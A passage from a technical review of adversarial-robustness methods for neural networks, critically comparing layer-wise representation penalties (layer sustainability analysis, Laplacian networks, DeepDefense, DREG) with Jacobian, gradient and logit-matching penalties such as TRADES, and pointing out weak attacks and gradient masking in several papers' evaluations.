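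A well-run PGD attack should leave fewer images correctly classified than FGSM. PGD was the stronger attack on all three networks before contrastive training, but FGSM was stronger afterwards, including at a larger perturbation budget. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to training with PGD and not FGSM, which makes FGSM an unseen attack. But an attacker can also choose FGSM, so the ResNet-50's robust accuracy is at most the 55.28% measured under FGSM, not the 68.67% measured under PGD. The reversal is also a sign of gradient masking.

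The PGD attack seems to have been weak, because it left the undefended ResNet-50 with 15.59% accuracy, while Bui and colleagues and Park and colleagues both reduced undefended networks to zero accuracy with almost the same budget. Ghosh and colleagues also did not use AutoAttack. Given what happened to the prototype defence, these results are not good evidence that C-LEAD works.

### Does similarity in deep layers cause robustness?

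Pulling clean and adversarial representations together makes sense only if their similarity contributes to robustness. Ghofrani and colleagues compared the two sets of representations at every layer of a ResNet-50, after training with cross-entropy, contrastive learning or supervised contrastive learning. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

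Each row of $X$ is the representation of a clean image, and the same row of $Y$ is that of its attacked copy. Both matrices first have the mean of each column subtracted. A value of 1 means that the two sets of representations differ at most by a rotation and a change in overall size.

After ordinary training, the representations of clean and attacked inputs became very different towards the end of the network. This agrees with earlier work by Cianfarani and colleagues, which, according to Valentim and colleagues, found that similarity in undefended networks is high in early layers and close to zero at the last one. After adversarial training, the representations were similar throughout the network, whichever loss the training used.

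Contrastive learning without labels produced a dip in similarity in the intermediate layers and was less robust than the other methods. Adversarial training of the whole network with labels reduced the dip and improved robustness. When Ghofrani and colleagues increased the perturbation budget during training, similarity rose, mostly in the later layers. They concluded that greater similarity, especially near the end of a network, improves robustness.

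The experiments support a correlation between similarity and robustness but not that causal claim, because Ghofrani and colleagues never changed similarity on its own. A larger budget in adversarial training changes weights throughout the network, which could raise robustness and similarity separately. Retraining the whole network could do the same, and it also introduces labels.

Near the output, the link between similarity and robustness is also close to being true by definition. The classifier computes its label from the last hidden layer, so an attack that leaves that layer almost unchanged will usually leave the label the same. High similarity there is partly a description of robustness, so it cannot explain why a network is robust. The dip in the intermediate layers is more interesting for this reason, but the evidence for it comes from comparing only a few training methods.

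CKA can also be misleading. If an attack shifted every representation by the same vector, CKA would still be 1 because it subtracts the averages, even though the shift might carry many images across a class boundary. A network that hides its gradient would also score well, because gradient-based attacks would fail and hardly move its representations.

A better test would keep the adversarial training the same and change only the penalty. Bui and colleagues come closest to this. Their local term, which directly pulls the two representations together, raised accuracy under PGD by 3.3 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they report results only for all the terms combined, which gained at most 0.6 points over standard adversarial training on the residual network. When Park and colleagues added their loss to the recipe of Wang and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack did not improve. All of these losses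 act near the end of the network, where they should help most if Ghofrani and colleagues are right. Similarity may have some causal effect, but increasing it seems to add little robustness once a network has had strong adversarial training.

### Several layers under attack

Of these methods, only contrastive deep supervision applies its loss to several layers.

| Method | Layers with the loss | Attacks in the main tests | AutoAttack |
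|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Several intermediate stages | None | No |
| Bui and colleagues | One, after the last convolutional layer or near the output | PGD and two related attacks | No |
| Park and colleagues | One, the penultimate layer | PGD and AutoAttack | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | One, the encoder's output | FGSM, PGD and C&W | No |

In their adversarial contrastive pretraining, Ghofrani and colleagues also apply the loss only at the encoder's output. They report AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100.

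None of these papers compares penalising one layer with penalising several under a strong attack. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of penalised layers but measured only clean accuracy. Bui and colleagues penalised one layer at a time in a small network and attacked it with 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 36.46% with the penalty after the second convolutional layer, 37.06% after the fourth and 37.31% after either of the next two layers. On MNIST, it was highest with the penalty after the fourth convolutional layer, at 95.06%, compared with 93.88% after the second and 94.26% after the last hidden layer. Later layers did slightly better than early ones, but the differences are about a point or less, and Bui and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

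Mustafa and colleagues varied the number of penalised layers in their ablation, but they tested robustness with the same ten-step PGD attack that had badly overstated that of their defence. A convincing comparison would start from a method that remains robust under AutoAttack, such as AFA or TRADES, and divide a fixed total penalty weight among one, two or more layers.

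## Choosing which layers to penalise by measuring how perturbations grow

In the work described so far, researchers chose which layers to penalise by judgement or by trying a few positions. But an attack's effect grows unevenly through a network, so it seems sensible to measure where that effect is greatest and put the penalty there. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022) built a method on this idea in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*.

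### Layer sustainability analysis

Layer sustainability analysis (LSA) starts with a network that has had ordinary training. It attacks a sample of inputs, runs each clean input $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$ through the network, and computes the relative change at every layer that has weights:

$$C_l = \frac{\|h_l(x) - h_l(x')\|}{\|h_l(x)\|}$$

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these values over all the sampled inputs and layers. A layer joins the list of most vulnerable layers if

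$$C_l > \mu + \eta\,\sigma$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold that the researcher tunes for each network.

The following values are invented and, for simplicity, the same for every input. Their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation is about 0.15.

| Layer | Relative change (invented) | Growth since the previous layer | Selected with η = 0.5 | Selected with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | – | No | No |
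| 1 | 0.25 | × 5 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | × 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | × 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.30 | × 0.75 | No | No |

The cut-off is about 0.38 with $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.45 with $\eta = 1$. With $\eta = 1.5$, it rises to 0.53 and LSA selects no layers.

The example also shows that LSA measures how much change has accumulated by a given layer, not how much that layer adds. Layer 1 enlarges the change fivefold, but LSA doesn't select it at any of these thresholds. At the lowest threshold, LSA selects layer 3, even though that layer reduces the change. To find the layers that amplify a perturbation, one would have to divide each layer's value by the previous layer's.

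The second part of the method, AT-LR (layer-wise regularised adversarial training), adds the relative change at the selected layers to the loss of any form of adversarial training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x', y) + \sum_{l \in M} \gamma_l\, C_l$$

Here $M$ is the list of selected layers and $\gamma_l$ is the penalty weight at layer $l$. Because $C_l$ is a ratio, the network can't lower it by shrinking the whole representation, but it can still lower it in other useless ways. Suppose the clean representation has length 1 and the attack moves it by 0.5. If the layer gains one unit that always outputs 10, and the next layer ignores that unit, the clean length becomes about 10.05 and the relative change falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The network's output is the same as before for every input.

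### What the selected layers gained

Khalooei and colleagues compared penalties at different layers only on Moon, a toy problem of separating two interleaved half-circles of points. Their network had three hidden layers of 100 units, and LSA selected the third, which they number 2. The table gives accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

| Type of adversarial training | No penalty | Penalty at layer 0 | Penalty at layer 1 | Penalty at layer 2 |
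|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.33% | 80.74% | 81.51% | 84.01% |
| PGD | 76.61% | 76.22% | 75.16% | 77.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 78.35% | 76.34% | 77.38% | 81.53% |
| TRADES | 74.20% | 76.37% | 76.98% | 81.25% |

Penalising the selected layer gave the best result in every row and harmed clean accuracy the least. With TRADES, penalising layer 0 or 1 lowered clean accuracy from 96.17% to about 87%, while penalising layer 2 raised it to 96.67%.

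But layer 2 is also the last hidden layer, so the simpler rule "penalise the last hidden layer" would have led to the same choice. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

On larger networks, the paper compares penalising one layer with using no penalty, so those results don't show whether the layer LSA picked was better than another layer would have been. It is also unclear whether the penalised layer was the one LSA picked. For the MNIST network, the paper first names layer 2 as the most vulnerable and then layer 0, which it penalises. For VGG-19, tested on CIFAR-10, it names layer 0 but penalises layer 1.

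The gains on CIFAR-10 were small. At a budget of 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 72.21% to 73.35% for VGG-19 and from 47.11% to 48.17% for a wide residual network. The paper's reported improvements of "8.52%" and "7.55%" are differences between sums of five accuracies, one for clean images and four for different attack budgets, so the average gain is about 1.6 percentage points.

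The MNIST results look much better, but there is little reason to trust them. At the training budget of 0.3 the penalty made almost no difference (97.17% compared with 96.97%), while at a budget of 0.5 it raised accuracy from 33.73% to 55.52%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give that grey image a single label, so its true robust accuracy is at most the share of the most common digit, about 11%. Both accuracies at 0.5 are far above this limit because FGSM is much weaker than the worst-case attack. All the accuracy tables in the paper use FGSM, so the smaller gains are doubtful too.

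### Limiting how quickly classes separate

Another method penalises abrupt changes between layers wherever they occur. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) did this in *Laplacian Networks* without perturbed inputs, by measuring how the similarity between images of different classes changes from one layer to the next.

A network with no training errors has separated every pair of images with different labels, even pairs that were very close together at the input. It must have stretched those small distances into large ones, and the same stretching lets a small perturbation change the label. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Lassance, 2020) sets out this reasoning at more length. The regulariser is meant to keep distances near the class boundaries from changing sharply. In this respect it is almost the opposite of the prototype conformity loss, which rewards a layer for pushing classes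 as far apart as possible.

For each batch, the method builds a graph at every layer. The images are the nodes, and the weight of an edge is the cosine similarity of the two images' representations at that layer. Let $S_l$ be the total weight of the edges between images of different classes. Up to constant factors, the penalty on a network with $d$ layers is

$$R = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{l} \big|S_l - S_{l-1}\big|$$

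Distances within a class don't enter into it, so the network is free to gather each class together.

As printed, however, this formula does not favour gradual change. If the total similarity between classes falls from 9 to 0 as 9, 6, 3, 0, the changes sum to $3 + 3 + 3 = 9$. If it goes 9, 9, 9, 0, the sum is also 9. Whenever the similarity never rises from one layer to the next, the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last matter. The penalty therefore limits the total separation between classes and discourages reversals, but it allows one layer to do all the separating. Squaring each change would fix this, since the sums would then be 27 and 81. Lassance and colleagues got their best results with a variant that squares the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from the edge weights. That changes the quantity measured at each layer, but the differences cancel in the same way.

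They trained ten 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with each method. The regulariser slightly lowered clean accuracy and made the networks more tolerant of random noise. Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues (2021), in *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods*, give the main figures:

| Disturbance | Error without the regulariser | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, signal-to-noise ratio of 33 | 66% | 49% |
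| Randomly erased activations | 55% | 34% |
| Weights rounded to a few bits | 76% | 50% |

They describe the attacks as weak. The drop in error from 66% to 49% under FGSM is much smaller than the gain Mustafa and colleagues measured in their layer ablation, and a closely related network kept almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. The other two rows, for erased activations and rounded weights, are better evidence because neither perturbation depends on a gradient, so gradient masking can't explain the gains. These gains suggest that the regulariser makes a network more tolerant of internal faults, regardless of its effect against attackers.

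### DeepDefense and the limits of a first-order argument

*DeepDefense*, the method of Lin and colleagues, also starts from the idea that perturbations grow through the layers. Instead of measuring the growth, it tries to make every penalised layer less sensitive by controlling the direction of the gradient. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \beta_i \left(1 - \frac{h_i \cdot \nabla_{h_i} L_{\text{task}}}{\|h_i\|\,\|\nabla_{h_i} L_{\text{task}}\|}\right)$$

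The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a layer's representation and the gradient of the loss at that layer. Training therefore turns the gradient towards the representation.

The argument for doing this uses a first-order Taylor expansion, written here for the input:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$$

If the gradient is exactly parallel to $x$, this product is zero for every perturbation $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$. Such perturbations do not change the loss to first order, but this is a much weaker property than robustness.

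An attacker can perturb the image in any direction, not only at right angles to it. Turning the gradient towards the image does not shorten it. If the gradient has length 10, a perturbation of length 0.1 along it raises the loss by about 1, whichever way it points. Lin and colleagues reply that perturbations parallel to the image mostly rescale existing features, and so tend to reinforce the signal. But a cosine of 1 between the gradient and the image means that scaling the image up increases the loss, so under perfect alignment this is the most harmful direction.

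The approximation also becomes inaccurate away from the image. Suppose the loss rises by $100t^2$ when the input moves a distance $t$ at right angles to the image. The slope is zero at the starting point, as the argument requires, but moving by 0.1 raises the loss by 1. A loss of this shape can also cause gradient masking.

Even the starting assumption fails on new images. With the penalty on the first three layers, the average cosine between the gradient and the representation at those layers was about 0.94 on the training images but only 0.52 to 0.54 on the test images. At a cosine of 0.54, the component of the gradient perpendicular to the representation still has 84% of the gradient's length.

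The results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the attack. Lin and colleagues trained each kind of network five times and attacked only images that all the networks had classified correctly. Using only these images makes the attacks comparable, but the results don't show the drop in clean accuracy that Lin and colleagues mention in their conclusion.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | DeepDefense, first layer | DeepDefense, first three layers |
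|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.21% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 73.17% | 74.57% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 0.12% | 42.52% | 55.41% | 57.82% |
| The same, aimed at particular wrong classes | 0.00% | 28.04% | 21.53% | 19.35% |
| Square Attack | 8.13% | 27.90% | 54.34% | 57.25% |

DeepDefense appears to be three times as robust as adversarial training against ordinary PGD, but it is less robust against the targeted attack. The lowest accuracy under any single attack in the comparison was 19.35% for DeepDefense on three layers and 21.63% for adversarial training, so the apparent advantage disappears when the attacker can choose the attack. The prototype network showed a similar pattern.

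The paper also reports AutoAttack scores of 86% to 88% for every network. These can't be right if the budget was the same, because AutoAttack includes the targeted attack, and the ordinary network scores 86.34% under AutoAttack but 0% under the targeted attack alone.

Penalising three layers instead of one added one to three points under most attacks but lost about two under the targeted attack, the strongest in the comparison. That loss is well within the variation between runs, but there is no evidence that the extra layers helped against the targeted attack.

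### Learning the layer weights in intrusion detection

A more ambitious approach is to learn during training how strongly to penalise each layer. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, using a small classifier that labels records of internet traffic as normal or malicious. The classifier has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and the data come from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of such records.

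Their layer vulnerability score is essentially the relative change from LSA, averaged over a batch. The loss combines it with the task loss on clean and attacked records and three other terms. One trains a small classifier at each hidden layer, one penalises differences between the clean and attacked gradients, and one penalises the squared distance between clean and attacked representations at the second hidden layer. The layer-wise term is

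$$0.3 \sum_{l} w_l\, V_l$$

where $V_l$ is the vulnerability score. The weights $w_l$ start at 1, and training adjusts them by gradient descent along with the rest of the network.

This can't work as intended. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_l$ is $0.3\,V_l$, which is never negative, so gradient descent always lowers the weight, and nothing stops it at zero. By the end of training the two weights were −19.286 and −19.122. A negative weight makes the term reward the network for making its representations *more* sensitive to attacks. Nasir and colleagues misread the sign when they interpret the more negative weight as stronger pressure on the more vulnerable layer.

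The weights may hardly depend on vulnerability. The optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a steadily positive gradient lowers a weight by about the learning rate, 0.001, at every step. Twenty epochs of about 1,030 batches each would take a weight from 1 to about −19.6, close to both reported values. On this estimate, the penalty changed sign around the end of the first epoch and rewarded what it was meant to penalise for the other nineteen.

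The vulnerability scores fell anyway, from 0.156 to 0.125 at the first layer and from 0.172 to 0.114 at the second. The other loss terms presumably caused this, since one of them directly pulls the clean and attacked representations together.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Attacks made on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Adversarial training | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
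| With layer-wise weights and small classifiers | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

The full method gained about four and a half points under FGSM and PGD, but it was still not robust. With only two labels, a detector that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time under any attack.

PGD was also weaker than FGSM against both defended networks because it took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its starting point, although the budget was 0.3. FGSM moves every feature by the full 0.3. Training used the same short-range PGD.

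It is doubtful whether the perturbed records correspond to traffic that could exist. The attack changes each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and Nasir and colleagues say that this limit keeps the traffic meaningful, but they do not check it. Some features, such as the protocol, are categories stored as whole numbers. Adding a fraction of a standard deviation to the protocol generally gives a value between two protocols, which no packet can have. Numerical features also depend on each other. If a record lists the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size, an attacker can't change one while leaving the other two alone. Some features describe the replies of the machine under attack, which the attacker doesn't directly control.

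A real attacker can also make changes that this test rules out. Padding packets or slowing a connection might move a feature by several standard deviations without breaking the attack. The measured accuracies are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the detector's accuracy against real evasion. A better test would modify actual traffic, confirm that the attack still works, and then recompute the features.

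The paper also proposes using the vulnerability score to detect attacks on a running system. But the score compares an attacked record with its clean original, which a running system doesn't have.

### Is the layer with the most growth the best one to penalise?

There are good reasons to doubt that the layers where perturbations grow most are the best ones to penalise. A large change in a representation is harmless if later layers are insensitive to its direction, and even a small change can alter the predicted class if it crosses a class boundary. Suppose an attack moves a representation by 5 in a direction that doesn't affect the output and by 0.1 in a direction that does. The harmless movement would account for almost all of the relative change, and so for most of the penalty.

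Some evidence from language models supports this doubt. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) measured the volatility of each hidden layer in models that classify film reviews. Volatility is roughly how sharply the loss changes as a layer's representation changes. It was low in the later layers of almost all the models, yet the volatility of those layers best predicted how vulnerable a model was to an attack that replaces words. Volatility differs from relative change, but the result shows that a layer with a small score can matter more than one with a large score.

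The large change may also start in an earlier layer. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) tested this by neutralising the effect of an attack at chosen layers of an image model. Neutralising it at the first layer alone restored high accuracy, but neutralising it only at the last few layers left accuracy near zero. This suggests that the right layer to intervene at can be well before the one where the damage is most visible. However, the experiment changed activations in a trained network. A training penalty might behave differently because the whole network can adapt to it.

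Another problem is that LSA measures how perturbations grow in a network with ordinary training, then applies the penalty to a network with adversarial training, which may rely on different layers. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) tested how much each layer mattered to a network's decisions by replacing the weights of one layer at a time with random values. Adversarial training made layers in the first two of four stages more important and barely affected the last stage. Measuring growth again during training would be a simple improvement.

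None of these studies has properly tested the selection rule. A good test would start from a method that remains robust under AutoAttack, and measure both the accumulated change and the growth at each layer on images kept out of the final evaluation. It would then train networks with the penalty at each possible position, with several runs per position, and tune the penalty's strength separately for each position so that a badly scaled penalty doesn't make a good layer look useless. It would compare these networks with one that has no penalty, one with a penalty at a random layer, and one with a penalty at the last hidden layer, using AutoAttack and an adaptive attack to measure the gains.

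The test would also need several architectures in which growth peaks at different depths, or it would have the same problem as the Moon experiment. If the best position for the penalty followed the peak from one architecture to the next, measuring growth would be worthwhile. If it stayed near the output wherever growth peaked, researchers could skip the measurement and penalise the last hidden layer.

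## Comparison with penalties on gradients, Jacobians and logits

A researcher can penalise the whole network's response to a change in its input instead of choosing particular layers to penalise. Most methods that do this date from 2014 to 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines. Some limit derivatives with respect to the input, which requires no perturbed copy of it. Others match the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs.

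The methods require very different amounts of compute. An ordinary training step consists of one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about 11 times as much compute, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass.

### Limiting every layer's derivatives

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio proposed the deep contractive network, which has a contractive penalty at every layer. With squared norms, the loss is

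$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_l \lambda_l \left\| \frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}} \right\|_F^2$$

Each matrix contains the derivatives of one layer's output with respect to the previous layer's output, not the network's input. According to *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019), Gu and Rigazio first proposed penalising the Jacobian of the whole network but did not implement this because of the amount of computation required.

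By the chain rule, the whole network's Jacobian is the product of these layer matrices. Making every factor small makes the product small, but robustness doesn't require every factor to be small. Suppose the input is a voice signal $v$ and a hiss $n$. One hidden unit computes $v + n$, another computes $n$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The output is $v$, so the squared norm of the whole Jacobian is only 1, but the first layer contributes 3 to the layer-wise penalty and the second contributes 2. The penalty therefore discourages the network from detecting noise and subtracting it.

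In this toy example, the network could ignore $n$, but in a real recording the voice and hiss are mixed. The same objection applies to matching clean and noisy activations in early layers. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier reports that layer-wise penalties lowered clean accuracy and made networks only slightly more robust.

### Limiting the whole network's Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues penalise the Jacobian $J$ of the logits with respect to the input:

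$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \|J(x)\|_F^2$$

For small random noise, this is nearly the same as penalising the squared distance between the clean and noisy logits. The equivalence follows from the Taylor expansion that Salazar and colleagues used for hidden layers.

Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, which means 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this with a random estimate. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1, with one component for each of the $C$ classes, and use the identity

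$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\; \mathbb{E}_v\, \|v^\top J\|^2$$

The product $v^\top J$ is the gradient of a sum of the logits weighted by $v$, so one backward pass computes it. For one image with ten classes, the estimate of the squared Jacobian norm from one random vector can have a standard deviation of up to about 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces this to roughly 12%. In tests, training with one random vector gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact calculation. It took about 1.3 times as much computation as training without the penalty on MNIST, and up to about twice as much for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

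The penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 in a small convolutional network, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the norm to 184.2 but gave the best clean accuracy, 80.7%. A network can therefore generalise well to new images and still be very sensitive to small changes in them.

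Hoffman and colleagues also found that the penalty alone protected MNIST networks better than adversarial training did, under both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. But their adversarial training was weak, because it used FGSM with a budget of at most 0.01, while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255, more than twelve times as much.

The CIFAR-10 attacks were not entirely reliable either. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some ResNet-18 images at every distance tested, and Hoffman and colleagues say they had not tuned it carefully. When they combined the penalty with adversarial training, the PGD results were mixed. They suspect that PGD missed nearby adversarial examples because the penalty had changed the loss around each image. On ImageNet, in a single run, the penalty helped against attacks but not visibly against random noise. This is surprising because the penalty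 limits the average effect of random noise rather than the worst case. They suggest that the network was already robust to noise.

### Limiting the gradient of the loss

A closely related penalty limits the gradient of the task loss instead of the derivatives of every logit:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L_{\text{task}}\|^2$$

Hoffman and colleagues trace the gradient penalty to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. One backward pass computes the input gradient and a second differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights, hence the name. Training takes somewhat more than twice the computation of training without the penalty.

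To first order, an FGSM attack that changes every input value by $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image has a gradient of only 0.01, an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ raises the loss by about 0.96. Penalizing the gradient reduces this increase without generating adversarial examples.

But the network can also shrink the gradient without becoming more robust. With two classes and a logit difference of $m$ in favour of the correct one, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Multiplying all logits by 10 raises $m$ from 1 to 10 and makes the gradient of the loss about 600 times smaller. The class boundary does not move, so the adversarial examples remain. The logit-ratio objective in AutoAttack can get around this kind of gradient masking. A penalty on the logits' Jacobian does not encourage such rescaling,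 because multiplying the logits by 10 would make the penalty 100 times larger.

Researchers long considered input-gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues (2024) challenged this view in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* with a penalty computed only on unperturbed images. They found that its success depends heavily on smooth activation functions, plausibly because the slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1, so the gradient may change abruptly when the image is slightly perturbed.

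Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues obtained 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet by limiting the gradient's size. State-of-the-art adversarial training with three PGD steps obtained 56%, but their method used 60% as much computation. They also improved robustness considerably by training the gradient to concentrate on the edges in an image, without limiting the gradient's size.

Their networks also stayed robust in standardised tests. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public benchmark that tests published defences mainly with AutoAttack, lists the largest of these networks at 53.82% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture, Swin-L, reaches 59.56%. Adversarial training still gives better results, but a derivative penalty can produce substantial robustness without adversarial examples or hidden-layer targets.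 None of the hidden-layer penalties that trained without adversarial examples has comparable evidence of robustness.

### DREG brings back the layer-wise penalty

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposed another penalty on every layer:

$$R = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_i \phi'(z_i^{(l)})^2\, \|W_i^{(l)}\|^2$$

Here $z_i^{(l)}$ is the input to unit $i$'s activation function, $\phi'$ is that function's slope, and $W_i^{(l)}$ contains the unit's incoming weights. Martnishn describes this combination of local and activation-dependent regularisation as underexplored.

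The DREG penalty is essentially that of the deep contractive network. In a fully connected layer, the derivative of unit $i$ with respect to input $j$ is $\phi'(z_i) W_{ij}$, and the inner sum in the DREG formula is the sum of the squares of these derivatives. With ReLU, whose slope is either 0 or 1, the penalty is the squared weights of the active units. It requires only a forward pass, which takes less computation than the Jacobian of the whole network. The published code runs a second forward pass for this, though an implementation could reuse the first.

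Martnishn ran 960 experiments, combining four activation functions, six regularisation settings, eight datasets and five random seeds. All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers and no convolutions or attention. The penalty weight was always about 0.003.

Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation (which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector) and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's advantage was statistically significant over no regulariser, but not over dropout or spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation had a lower average than dropout and did worse than no regulariser on clean data, so these results do not support Martnishn's conclusion that layer-wise methods outperform the rest.

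These experiments provide almost no evidence about robustness to input perturbations. In the version of MNIST that Martnishn calls "messy", 40% of the training images have wrong labels, but the pixels are unchanged. DREG had its largest advantage on this dataset, 1.29 percentage points over the average of the other settings. Another "messy" dataset consists of Yelp reviews to which Martnishn added no noise.

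Only the heartbeat recordings have perturbed inputs. The noise added to them has ten times the power of the signal, and DREG's advantage was 0.07 points. If the training recordings contained the same noise, which the description leaves unclear, the result would provide little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar perturbations. The paper also measures noise robustness by comparing average accuracy on clean and messy data, but the two groups contain different tasks, so much of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks and warns against applying the findings to them.

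### Matching outputs under noise

Stability training, which Zheng, Song and colleagues introduced in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016), is an early consistency penalty on a network's output:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\xi)\big)$$

The noise $\xi$ is Gaussian. For a classifier, $D$ compares the output probabilities for the clean and noisy images. The task loss uses only the clean image, so the network never has to learn the label from the noisy copy. Training takes about twice the usual compute because each image passes through the network twice. Zheng and colleagues focused mainly on everyday distortions, such as JPEG compression and cropping, so their results do not show whether the method resists attacks.

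This is the same approach as IRL with the hidden-layer terms removed, apart from the noisy task loss.

### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) applied output matching to attacked images in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their method trains on clean and adversarial images and adds a penalty on the distance between their logits $z$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x,y) + L_{\text{task}}(x_{\text{adv}},y) + \lambda\, \|z(x) - z(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2$$

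This formula omits the weighting of the task losses. With $k$ attack steps, each training step takes about $k + 2$ forward-backward passes. Kannan and colleagues reported what looked like a breakthrough on ImageNet, where accuracy under PGD rose from 1.5% for earlier work to 27.9%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-tested the defence later that year in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Under the same conditions, with a budget of 16/255 and attacks aimed at chosen wrong labels, they measured an accuracy of 0.6%. Running PGD, an existing attack, for many more steps was enough to produce this result. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defended network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network, which made it harder for an attack with few steps to make progress.

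The penalty measures only the differences that the training attack finds. Suppose the worst allowed perturbation changes the logits by 8, but a short attack finds a change of only 2. The penalty, which is the square of the change, is then 4 instead of 64. If training makes the loss bumpier and the attack now finds a change of only 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.25, even though the worst perturbation still changes the logits by 8. Matching the outputs on weakly attacked inputs can therefore make a network resist the training attack without making it robust.

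The same can happen with a penalty on hidden layers, if it depends on adversarial examples that training generates.

Some forms of logit pairing may still help, despite the re-test. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined several variants. Two of them, which took little computation and used no adversarial examples, only made the attacker's optimisation harder. Adversarial logit pairing could add some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

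### TRADES

The method known as TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), also matches outputs, and it has survived much stronger tests. Its starting point is that a network's error under attack has two parts. Some images are wrong even without an attack, while others are correct but lie so close to a class boundary that an attacker can push them across it. The loss has a term for each:

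$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The attack searches for the largest mismatch between the outputs, and training then reduces it. The matching term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. Training usually approximates the maximum with about ten PGD steps, which brings the compute to about 12.

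RobustBench lists TRADES at 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the original version of standard adversarial training at 44.04%. Both use WideResNet-34-10, though the TRADES perturbation budget is very slightly smaller, at 0.031 instead of 8/255. The matching term probably does not account for the whole gap. Researchers later found that adversarial training overfits badly if it runs too long, and that stopping early recovers most of the lost robustness. A standard adversarially trained network from that work reaches 53.42% on RobustBench, though it is larger than the TRADES network.

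The results for TRADES and adversarial logit pairing show that matching outputs can be part of a defence that withstands AutoAttack. The two differ in the training attack, the measure of mismatch, the dataset and the budget, so we cannot tell from these results which difference mattered most.

### Attacking the hidden layers during training

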